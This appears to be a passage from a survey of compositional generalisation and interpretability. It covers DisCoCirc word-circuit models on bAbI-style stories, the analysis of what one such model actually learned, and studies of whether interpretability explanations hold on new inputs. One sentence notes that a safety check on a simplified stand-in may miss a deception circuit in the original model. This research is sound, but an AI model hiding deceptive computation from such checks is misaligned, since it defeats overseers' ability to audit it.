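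In all of these experiments, people knew the right parts in advance. Nobody has a list of the parts for a language model, or the rule for joining them. Separating concepts that people recognise can make such a model easier to read, but those concepts may be the wrong parts, or later layers may mix them together again.

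## A model built from readable parts: what it got wrong and how that was explained

A structure that matched the task helped networks draw bumps in new places and handle new mixtures of modules. Duneau takes this further in the experimental half of the 2025 study that defined the two properties, using models that have a separate part for every word and combine the parts according to the grammar of the text. Training adjusts only what happens inside each part. This readable structure wasn't enough to make the models generalise reliably, but it let Duneau work out what one of them had learned instead.

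### From a story to a circuit

DisCoCirc, the method behind these models, treats each sentence as an operation on the people and things in it. In the story "Andrew moved to the park. Clara went to the kitchen. Andrew picked up the milk," Andrew, Clara, the milk and the two places each get a wire, which carries the model's current representation of them. "Moved" is a box on one wire. "To" is a box with a hole in it, and putting "moved" in the hole makes a box on two wires, Andrew's and the park's. The second sentence puts a similar box on the wires of Clara and the kitchen. The third sentence acts on Andrew's wire after the first has changed it.

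The word "moved" is the same box, with the same weights, wherever it occurs, so the models are syntactically compositional by construction. Nobody needs causal interventions to show that a model uses these parts, because it can't compute its answer without them.

To answer "Is Andrew in the park?", the model builds a small circuit for each of two assertions, "Andrew is in the park" and "Andrew is not in the park". It discards the wires of people and things the question does not mention. It then measures how much the rest of the story overlaps with each assertion, and answers with the one that overlaps more.

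Duneau built two kinds of model on this plan. In the neural kind, a wire carries a list of numbers, a box is a small neural network, and the overlap is an inner product. As an invented example, suppose the story leaves the numbers (3, 1) on the two wires, the positive assertion is (1, 0), and the negative one is (0, 1). The overlaps are 3 and 1, so the answer is yes.

*Quantum Algorithms for Compositional Text Processing* (2024) proposed the other kind, in which the boxes are adjustable operations on a quantum computer and each wire carries one qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. Duneau simulated these circuits on an ordinary computer. The two kinds differ mainly in how they combine wires. The neural models put the lists end to end, so two wires of 12 numbers each make a list of 24. The quantum models use the tensor product, which Smolensky used to bind fillers to roles. The joint state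 of two qubits can record how they are related, for instance that they match, without fixing the value of either.

### Stories about who is where

The stories come from bAbI, a set of twenty simple question-answering tasks that Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. A program simulates a small world in which characters walk between places and handle objects. It then generates a story from these events, along with questions and their answers. Task 6 has yes-or-no questions that each depend on a single sentence of the story.

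Duneau generated new stories in the same style, with eight people, eight places and four objects. The people move between places and pick up or put down objects. Every question asks whether a certain person is in a certain place, so the objects don't affect the answer. To answer correctly, a model has to find the last place that person went.

### Four tests and a score

Hupkes and colleagues proposed five tests of compositional behaviour, and Duneau adapted four of them to these stories.

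| Test | What is different about the harder stories |
|---|---|
| Productivity | They have more sentences. |
| Systematicity | They pair people and places in new ways. |
| Substitutivity | They replace verbs with synonyms, such as "journeyed" for "went". |
| Overgeneralisation | Their answers in the training data are wrong. |

For the last test, Hupkes and colleagues had in mind children who say "goed" instead of "went", which suggests they have learned a rule and are applying it too widely. Duneau deliberately gave some training stories the wrong answer, then checked whether the trained model answered them correctly anyway. A model that answers correctly has followed the rule despite its training data, while one that repeats the wrong answers has memorised them.

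The fifth test, localism, checks whether a phrase contributes the same meaning whatever surrounds it. The DisCoCirc models pass it automatically, because each box always performs the same computation.

To compare models, Duneau combines the accuracy on a base set A with the accuracy on a harder set B:

CFACT = max(0, acc_A − acc_B)

CSCORE = (1 − 2 · CFACT) · acc_A

CFACT, the compositionality factor, is the drop in accuracy. CSCORE, the compositionality score, is the accuracy on the base set after a penalty for that drop. With accuracies of 0.95 and 0.725, the drop is 0.225, and the score is (1 − 0.45) × 0.95, or about 0.52. The other rows below show invented models for comparison.

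| Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Drop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.52 |
| 0.725 | 0.725 | 0 | 0.725 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The scores are easy to misread. Half the answers are yes, so a model that guesses at random scores 0.5, nearly as high as the model in the top row. The second model scores much higher than the first, although it is no better on the hard stories and a good deal worse on the easy ones. For any accuracy on B that is better than chance, the score is highest when accuracy on A is equally low. The score measures how evenly a model performs, so judging how well it performs requires looking at the two accuracies.

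### How the models did

| Test | Best neural models | Best quantum models |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | about 0.52 | about 0.52 |
| Substitutivity | about 0.65 | about 0.65 |
| Systematicity | at most 0.5 | above 0.6 |

On productivity and substitutivity, both kinds of model got roughly 90 to 97% of the training stories right and 70 to 80% of the test stories. The test scores are well above chance, so the models had learned something that carries over to new stories. But none came close to the perfect score a model would get if it had learned what each word does in these stories.

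Accuracy on the synonym test fell as more words were replaced. Duneau suspects that story length is part of the cause, since longer stories have more words to replace. If so, the model's trouble with productivity also explains some of its errors on synonyms.

Systematicity is the test closest to the "jump around right" experiments. The nonlinear neural model dropped to chance on its test stories, even though it had a box for each person and each place and the grammar connected these boxes correctly in every new pairing.

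On overgeneralisation, when up to 30% of the training answers were wrong, the quantum model still answered most of the stories with wrong training answers nearly as well as the rest, as one would expect from a model that had learned a rule. The neural model showed no clear trend. Its accuracy dropped about as much from training stories to new ones of the same kind whether all the training answers were correct or half were wrong. It seems to have been memorising in both cases.

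The gap between the two kinds of model is weaker evidence than it looks. Each figure is for the best model Duneau found, and the neural models needed far more tuning, which some did not get because time ran short. Some of the neural models in the systematicity test reused settings from another task. Duneau leaves a proper comparison to future work.

The scores may also be too high for both kinds of model. Duneau trained the models only on easy stories, but used a validation set that included some harder ones to choose which version of each model to keep. This is a reasonable way to pick a good model, but it gave the harder stories some influence on the result. When Duneau repeated the productivity experiment on five different divisions of the data, the scores were generally lower, partly because less data was left for choosing between versions. The scores of the quantum models trained in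 the standard way varied most between divisions.

### Taking the model apart

Duneau then took the quantum model from the productivity test and tried to find out why it did worse on longer stories. The method runs fragments of a story through the model and compares the states in which they leave the wires. The overlap between two states ranges from 0, when they are as different as possible, to 1, when they are the same.

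Many differences between fragments, such as what happened to the milk, don't affect the answer. Duneau therefore attached one of the two assertions to each fragment before comparing them, which filters out whatever is irrelevant to that assertion. Each comparison gives two overlaps, one for "is in" and one for "is not in".

The first step was to inspect the individual boxes, which showed that the model had grouped the people together and the places together. It had also sorted the movement verbs into two sets, although they all mean the same thing in these stories. The boxes in the larger set had almost no effect by themselves, so for those verbs the box for "to" must be what moves the person. The words for objects were grouped less neatly, presumably because they mattered little in training.

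The simplest fragments also worked. "Andrew moved to the park" almost perfectly matched the assertion that he is in the park. A fragment in which nothing happens matched the assertion that he is not in the park. The model got this second case right even though no training story introduces a character who does nothing.

The trouble began when Duneau compared fragments with one another.

| Fragments compared | Overlap if the model were right | Overlap found |
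|---|---|---|
| Andrew goes to the park / Andrew goes to the kitchen | Low | Close to 0 |
| Andrew goes to the park / Clara goes to the park | Low | Close to 0 for "is not in", but high for "is in" |
| Andrew goes to the park, then the kitchen / the same in reverse | Low | Fairly high |
| Andrew goes to the kitchen, then the park / Andrew goes to the park | High | About 0.5 |
| Andrew goes to the park, then Clara does / Andrew goes to the park | High | About 0.5 |
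| Clara goes to the park, then Andrew does / the same in reverse | High | Low |

The first row shows that the model registers which place somebody visits. The second shows that it is much worse at registering who the visitor is. A visit from Clara has much the same effect on the result for "Andrew is in the park" as a visit from Andrew. The remaining rows show that earlier visits and other visitors affect the result when they shouldn't.

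Duneau concludes that the model answers something closer to "Is somebody in the park?" than "Is Andrew in the park?" If so, given "Clara moved to the park. Andrew moved to the kitchen", the model should tend to answer yes when asked whether Andrew is in the park. Duneau sorted the stories by how many of their sentences involved the place in the question, and found the predicted pattern. When someone else was in that place, the model tended to be wrong, and most of its mistakes were answering yes when the correct answer was no. Longer stories have more movements between places, so this situation arises more often in them, which accounts for the fall in accuracy on the productivity test.

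### Where the wrong question came from

The wiring helps to explain how such an error is possible. Clara's move to the park involves only her wire and the park's. The model discards Clara's wire before it answers, so her visit can only affect the answer through the park's wire. Her visit evidently left something on that wire that could be confused with a visit from Andrew. Training on short stories would have done little to correct this, because if Andrew is the only person who goes near the park, "Is somebody in the park?" and "Is Andrew in the park?" have the same answer. Duneau suspected a bias of this kind in the shorter stories, because the quantum model overfitted most when its training began with them and gradually added longer ones.

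This is a real example of the problem with the faulty "twice": the training stories didn't pin down what one of the parts means.

Another cause is specific to quantum circuits. When Andrew goes from the kitchen to the park, the model should forget that he was in the kitchen, and forgetting is irreversible. Quantum operations are reversible unless there are spare qubits to discard, so without them some trace of the kitchen always remains. Duneau used very few spare qubits, was not surprised that the model forgot badly, and suggests adding more as one improvement.

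But reversibility can't be why the whole family did poorly on longer stories, because the neural models have no such restriction and scored about the same. They may also have learned to check for "somebody", or they may have failed in some other way, but nobody has examined how one works internally to find out.

### How well the explanation fits

"Is somebody in the park?" summarises the mistakes well, but it doesn't match every row of the table. A model that answered exactly that question would give the same answer whether Andrew or Clara arrived first, so the overlap in the last row should be high, and it is low. It would also answer no once Andrew had left an otherwise empty park. The third row suggests that this model often doesn't, in which case "Has somebody been to the park?" might be a more accurate summary. Duneau claims only that the question the model answers is "closer to" the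 one about somebody, and calls the split in its accuracy approximate.

The overlaps also measure how similar two fragments are, but not which answer either of them favours. Duneau points out that a change in just one of the two overlaps could reverse the answer, but did not check whether the changes went in the right direction. The pattern of mistakes is evidence that they often didn't.

Story length might also explain that pattern. Stories with more visitors to the park tend to be longer, and a model might get worse with length for other reasons, such as small errors that build up from one box to the next. One way to test this is to change only "Clara moved to the park" to "Clara moved to the garden" in a story. The length stays the same, so if the original explanation is right, the false yes should disappear. Duneau doesn't report such a test, but it would be easy to run.

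Despite these gaps, this account is more useful than most in this field. It is one sentence long, came from studying fragments with two or three nouns, and indicates roughly which of the much longer stories the model tends to get wrong.

### An earlier model that confused north with west

The year before, *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing* (Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results with the same method on a different task. In its stories, people walk in some direction, turn, and follow one another, and the question is whether two of them end up going the same way. The quantum models were trained on stories with at most eight people and tested on stories with more.

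With two directions, north and south, the model got everything right on stories with up to 20 people. Duneau and colleagues also ran a sample of stories with up to 30 people on a real quantum computer and found no significant drop in accuracy. With four directions, accuracy stayed above 80% on stories with up to 20 people.

The researchers had given these earlier models more than wiring. Everyone in the stories shared a single representation, "person", so the model could not treat Alice differently from Bob. The researchers also wrote some meanings by hand. "Goes in the opposite direction of" was defined as "follows" and then "turns around", and in the four-direction model "turns around" was defined as "turns left" done twice. The 2025 models had to learn separately that Andrew and Clara are the same sort of thing and that "went" means "journeyed". The tasks are too different for a strict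 comparison, but the hand-written meanings probably account for part of the earlier success.

Even two-direction training did not guarantee generalisation. Duneau and colleagues repeated it on five divisions of the data and kept the best model from each. All five models were perfect on the training stories and on others of the same size, but only four were perfect on larger stories. The five had the same parts and wiring, so the difference must lie in what the parts had learned.

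The boxes in these models were small enough to draw. The state of one qubit is a point on or inside a sphere, and a box like "turns around" is a rotation. In the two-direction model, north and south sat near opposite poles, and "turns around" was very nearly a half turn. The small error added up with each repetition, so turning around thirty times had about the same effect as turning around once. The model still got a perfect score because "follows" moved each person's state back towards the nearest pole, so the error was visible only in the drawings. The model would probably fail on a story in which someone turned around more than about 15 times in a row.

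The drawings showed a worse error in the four-direction model. It had placed north close to west and south close to east, so it was in effect working with two directions. This did little harm to its accuracy because few of the stories ended with people at right angles to each other. Duneau and colleagues then added a sentence to the end of each story. Accuracy fell when they added "turns left" or "turns right", which puts many more people at right angles, and rose to 100% when they added "follows", because the model always handled that correctly.

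The model could hardly have done otherwise, because recording four directions takes two bits and each person had only one qubit. The perfect model that Duneau and colleagues built by hand needed two qubits per person. So the parts were connected correctly, but they were too small for the information they had to hold. The 2025 models also had one qubit for each noun and had to distinguish eight places, so limited capacity may have contributed to their mistakes.

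Duneau and colleagues also tested a Transformer, a recurrent network and GPT-4 on the same stories, and all three scored close to chance on the larger ones. They say the comparison is unfair. The Transformer and the recurrent network had to learn thirty names, around 60% of their vocabulary, from a few hundred stories. The Transformer got only about 66% of its training stories right, so it had barely learned the task it was supposed to generalise. GPT-4 received the stories in batches of 50 in April 2024, and its results don't show how current models would perform.

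Other circuits with built-in structure show a similar drop. In *Compositional Concept Generalization with Variational Quantum Circuits* (2025), the best quantum models for matching captions to images used one qubit per noun. One version scored 100% on its training data and 62.5% on the test data.

### How much the researchers supplied

Duneau's scores show that the word-by-word structure was not sufficient, but they don't show how much it helped, because nobody ran an ordinary network on the 2025 stories. A plain Transformer might have done worse, as in the earlier study, or just as well with enough data.

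The task is also tiny. In 2015, one of Weston and colleagues' systems already got 100% on the original version of task 6 after training on 1,000 questions, though it was told during training which sentences mattered. A recurrent network without that help got 48%. The original test questions weren't longer or more unusual than the training questions, so Duneau had to build harder sets. Weston and colleagues intended the tasks as a first test, not as a substitute for real text.

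Above all, people supplied the structure. Duneau followed a parser's output to lay out by hand the circuits for a language with two kinds of sentence. Someone had to decide that "to" connects a person with a place, and that the Andrew in the third sentence is the same Andrew as in the first. Duneau deliberately left out idioms, words whose meaning depends on context, and other parts of English that are hard to handle this way.

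Within those limits, the method has an advantage that should hold at larger scales, because it can test a fragment without simulating the whole story. Duneau and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to simulate one of their quantum circuits exactly grows exponentially with the number of people in the story, but a fragment about Andrew, Clara and the park takes little computation however long the full story is. An ordinary language model would be harder to study this way, because it has no ready-made box for "to" that can be run separately, and someone would first have to find one.

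## Does an explanation drawn from familiar inputs hold on new combinations?

Duneau found from small fragments that a model answered something like "Is somebody in the park?", and this finding still predicted many of the model's mistakes on longer stories. Researchers usually check an explanation only on the kind of input they used to find it. It may then be wrong about a new combination, even one the network handles correctly, because the explanation may leave out whatever the network relies on there.

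### Two explanations that fit every training command

Suppose a SCAN network is trained without any "around right" commands. Whenever one of its components is active on a training command, the network performs the action sequence four times. The component might detect the word "around" or the phrase "around left".

| Command | In training? | If it detects "around" | If it detects "around left" |
|---|---|---|---|
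| jump left | Yes | Inactive | Inactive |
| jump right | Yes | Inactive | Inactive |
| walk around left | Yes | Active | Active |
| jump around left | Yes | Active | Active |
| jump around right | No | Active | Inactive |

Researchers can't tell the two explanations apart by studying more training commands, or by running causal interventions on those commands. If they copy the component's state from "jump around left" into a run on "jump left", both explanations predict four repetitions.

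To separate the explanations, researchers have to run the network on "jump around right" and record the component's state. If the network turns right and jumps only once, the output doesn't show whether the component was inactive, or was active but later layers did not use it. If it was inactive, researchers can copy in the active state from "jump around left". If the network then repeats the right turn and jump four times, the rest of the network could have handled the command, and the only fault was that the component responded to too few commands.

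*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with more at stake. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish, which requires a gender, and its toy training data contain no female doctors and no men with other jobs. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el" might detect either doctors or men, and the training data fit both readings perfectly. The neuron is evidence of bias only if it detects doctors, because the model is then inferring gender from a profession.

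### Simplified stand-ins that stop matching

Many methods for interpreting a network first simplify its internal states, for instance by keeping only the few directions along which the states vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) checked whether such simplifications still describe the network on new inputs. They ran copies of a network on the simplified states and compared the copies' predictions with the original network's.

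The main task used strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. A two-layer Transformer had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten places after their partners. It was perfect on bracket arrangements seen in training, nearly perfect on new arrangements, and about 75% accurate on strings nested more than ten deep. To find the bracket that needs closing, the second layer compares a list of 32 numbers for the current position with the corresponding list for each earlier position.

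When Friedman and colleagues reduced these lists to four dimensions, the simplified network still made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements its predictions often differed, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated how well the original generalises. Another simplification, which gave all the attention to the single best match, behaved like the original except on the deepest strings. There it did slightly better, so it would have led someone to overestimate how well the original generalises.

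The reduced lists showed clearly whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but showed the exact depth only imprecisely. That is often enough for a simple string, but in a harder one the stand-in attends to a bracket two levels away from the right one. More generally, a feature that matters for new combinations may vary little among familiar inputs, and a method that keeps only the largest variations will then discard it.

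Some of the gap probably comes from length rather than novelty. The strings with familiar arrangements were at most 30 symbols long, while the training strings were usually longer, and fresh strings drawn in the same way as the training data gave almost the same results as long strings with new arrangements. But length can't explain the whole gap, because the stand-ins' attention also went wrong on new arrangements of up to 32 symbols.

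Friedman and colleagues found another gap in Transformers that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on Java functions and tested them on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplifying one attention head that helps the network copy earlier words preserved 75% of its correct predictions in Java, but as few as 61% in the other languages. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. There was no gap for Java functions with more deeply nested brackets.

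The simplifications generalised better on SCAN. Friedman and colleagues added extra verbs to the training set of the "jump" split, and the network then got about 99% of the held-out commands right. The simplifications fitted those commands as well as familiar ones. Earlier researchers had found that networks which pass this split represent "jump" much like the other verbs, so a simplification fitted to "walk" and "run" would suit "jump" too. The simplifications fitted commands longer than those in training slightly but consistently less well.

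### The same problem in larger models

Friedman and colleagues used small networks and simplified one component at a time. Later researchers have applied the tools now in common use to language models and found similar failures.

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders replace a model's activity with a combination of learned directions. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that these substitutes fail on new inputs because the model's activity moves into different directions. For example, if an explanation covers only the direction (1, 0) and the activity on new inputs lies along (0.8, 0.6), the explanation captures 0.8², or 64%, of the activity's squared size. Lim and colleagues define Δ as the distance between the directions the explanation covers and those that matter most on the new inputs.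 They prove that the avoidable loss always lies between two multiples of Δ², with multipliers that depend only on the new data.

They also propose a repair that rotates the learned directions towards the new activity without retraining. In their experiments, it identified causally important features at least as well as retraining on the new inputs. The repair needs a sample of the new inputs, though not the correct answers, so it can update an explanation but can't show beforehand that the old one would hold.

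Barez and colleagues point out that if researchers run a safety check on a simplified substitute and find no circuit for deception, the original model may still have one, since the two can produce the same output by different computations.

Circuits can also fail on inputs unlike those used to find them. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found circuits for several versions of the same task and tested each circuit on the other versions. One task lists objects in boxes and asks what a certain box contains. In a Qwen model with seven billion weights, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object, where 1 means that the circuit reproduces the whole model's preference for the right answer. Across four tasks and three models, they compared 136 pairs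 of versions. Both circuits worked on each other's version in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

A high score doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed sums with box questions and searched a Llama model for one circuit that handled both. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes, but circuits found for each task separately were nearly useless on the other task. Most of the joint circuit's connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits.

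The circuits were found without these inputs, but the models may have been trained on all the versions. The results show that explanations can fail to carry over from one familiar kind of input to another, which makes it riskier to assume that they cover new combinations. One remedy is to look for circuits that stay the same when the examples used to find them change. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits guaranteed to be stable in this way carry over better, for instance from photographs of crocodiles on land to photographs of crocodiles in water.

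### Forecasting which rule a network has learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to use networks' internal states on familiar inputs to predict how the networks would treat new ones. They trained 270 small Transformers to label strings of "(" and ")" as true or false. The training examples fit two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, closing brackets must also never outnumber opening ones, reading from the left.

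| String | Used in | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Training | True | True |
| ((() | Training | False | False |
|)( | Test | True | False |
| ))(( | Test | True | False |

All 270 networks labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but they labelled the test strings differently. On the test strings, 66 networks followed the counting rule every time, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. The training data fit both rules equally well, so neither is a mistake.

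Another 18 networks judged new strings by the first symbol alone, so they classified "())(" as true and "))((" as false. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suggest that these networks learned the rule early in training and later suppressed it, but only on familiar inputs. An explanation based on those inputs could describe everything the network does on them and still miss the rule it uses on new ones.

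Li and colleagues based their forecasts on how each attention head distributes its attention at the end of a string. Some heads give consistently more, or consistently less, attention to positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones than to other positions. A network with such a head seems to track nesting, so they predicted that it would apply the nesting rule to new strings.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head on familiar strings labelled most test strings by the nesting rule. Of all the networks that mostly followed the nesting rule on test strings, 68% had the head. The 96% is high partly because the two-layer networks tend to follow the nesting rule anyway. A fairer measure is how often a method ranks a randomly chosen network that mostly follows the rule above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, where 0.5 is chance.

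| Evidence used | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of its attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Its training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings are the number of layers, the number of heads, and the strength of a penalty on large weights. For networks trained like ones already studied, the settings predict the rule better than internal evidence does, so there is no need to look inside. Internal evidence becomes useful when the settings are new, though 0.73 is still well short of reliable.

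The other task was to turn English statements into questions. "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" In training, moving the first auxiliary verb always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" separates the two rules, because moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that focus on the main clause's auxiliary just before the network writes the question. Of the 79 networks, 59 had one. The ranking score was 0.76.

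Li and colleagues treat these heads as a sign of grammatical structure, but in the familiar sentences the main clause's auxiliary is also the first one. A head that detects the first auxiliary would pass the same check, just as the imaginary SCAN component might detect either "around" or "around left". The heads predict the rule to some extent, but the familiar sentences don't show what the heads detect.

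### A pattern can predict a rule without carrying it out

If the networks used these heads to apply the nesting rule, removing the heads' attention patterns should make the networks follow it less closely. Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly and tested the networks again.

The result depended on the type of head. Some heads always attend to positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, and networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the change. Others, which Li and colleagues call sign-matching heads, attend to those positions only if the whole string also has more closing brackets than opening ones. Networks with these heads followed the rule more after the change. The presence of either type predicted about equally well that a network followed the rule, even though sign-matching heads apparently made networks follow it less. Changing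 one head at a time had similar but weaker effects.

The reversal appears when Li and colleagues classify heads by their behaviour on the test strings. But when they classify heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they did for the main forecasts, removing either type tends to weaken the nesting rule. The classifications differ because, on the test strings, a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings instead favoured the positions they would have been expected to ignore.

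The question task avoids this complication, because Li and colleagues classified the heads on familiar sentences and then disabled them. Performance changed by less than one percentage point on average on the new sentences and didn't change on the familiar ones. The heads helped to predict the rule, but the networks could apply it without them, perhaps because other parts took over.

A pattern can predict which rule a network follows without implementing that rule, if both have the same cause. A network that computes nesting depth to reach its answer may also encode that depth in heads that contribute nothing to the answer. Li and colleagues compare this with genetics, where red hair is linked to people's response to painkillers although hair colour has no effect on pain.

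The reverse also happens. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether an eight-billion-parameter Llama model would answer altered questions correctly. One task, which Sutter and colleagues also used, was to complete a sentence that stops just before the recipient's name. Researchers already knew which internal state records whether the right name came first or second. Huang and colleagues copied this state from a new sentence into familiar sentences that the model had completed correctly. If the model then chose the names in the same position as the new sentence's correct name, they predicted that it would complete the new sentence correctly.

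This method ranked a right answer above a wrong one 99.7% of the time when the inputs used names from another language, compared with 76.7% for the model's own confidence. It was the best method in eight of ten tests with altered inputs. But some early-layer states that strongly affected the output predicted correctness poorly, perhaps because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right.

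So predicting a network's behaviour and explaining its mechanism are different things, although knowing the mechanism often helps with prediction. A reliable predictor is enough for deciding when to distrust a network, but changing the network requires knowing the causes. For example, strengthening the sign-matching heads to make a network respect nesting would probably have made it worse.

Huang and colleagues had to run the model on each new input. Li and colleagues used only familiar inputs, but they needed a large population of similar networks and a short list of possible rules, and nobody has either for a large language model.

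### What would show that an explanation covers new combinations

An intervention supports a claim about the conditions in which researchers tried it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that showing that a change to some state makes a model refuse requests doesn't establish that the same change will work on new kinds of prompt. Showing that an explanation is faithful within a tolerance doesn't establish that it will hold on new inputs either, because *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* defines such faithfulness relative to a chosen set of data. To support a claim about how a model processes "around right", researchers therefore need to test the explanation on that phrase.

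*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that if a network has internalised an algorithm that applies to an open-ended range of inputs, there is some reason to expect it to treat new inputs in the same way. This expectation is reasonable, but the heads that changed their behaviour on new strings show that it still needs testing.

Researchers could start by registering the exact output they expect from a SCAN network for each held-out command, including its mistakes, before they run it. If the network gets 90 of 100 commands right, anyone can predict those 90 outputs by assuming that it never errs, so researchers have to use the explanation to predict which ten it gets wrong and what it outputs instead. Registration also prevents them from adjusting the explanation after seeing the results. Interpretability researchers sometimes register their hypotheses.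 *SIFT* (2026), a study of methods for checking whether a model's written reasoning is genuine, reports that its registered hypotheses were only partly supported.

Researchers should also register their predictions for interventions on the held-out commands. For "jump around right", they would state whether the "around" component will be active and what the network will do when they switch it off. Interventions on familiar commands are a poor substitute. In the bracket networks, flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the test strings. The sizes of the two effects were only weakly correlated (ρ = 0.24).

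Li and colleagues combined forecasts with interventions on new inputs, but they forecast only which rule a network would follow, not its answer to each string. A full test would require both the outputs and the effects of the interventions to match the predictions, within limits set beforehand. If only the outputs match, the explanation is a useful indicator, like the sign-matching heads. If only the intervention effects match, researchers have probably found part of the mechanism but missed something that affects the new commands.

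If a prediction fails and researchers revise the explanation to fit the held-out commands, those commands become familiar inputs too. They then need to test the revised explanation on a new, unused set of commands.
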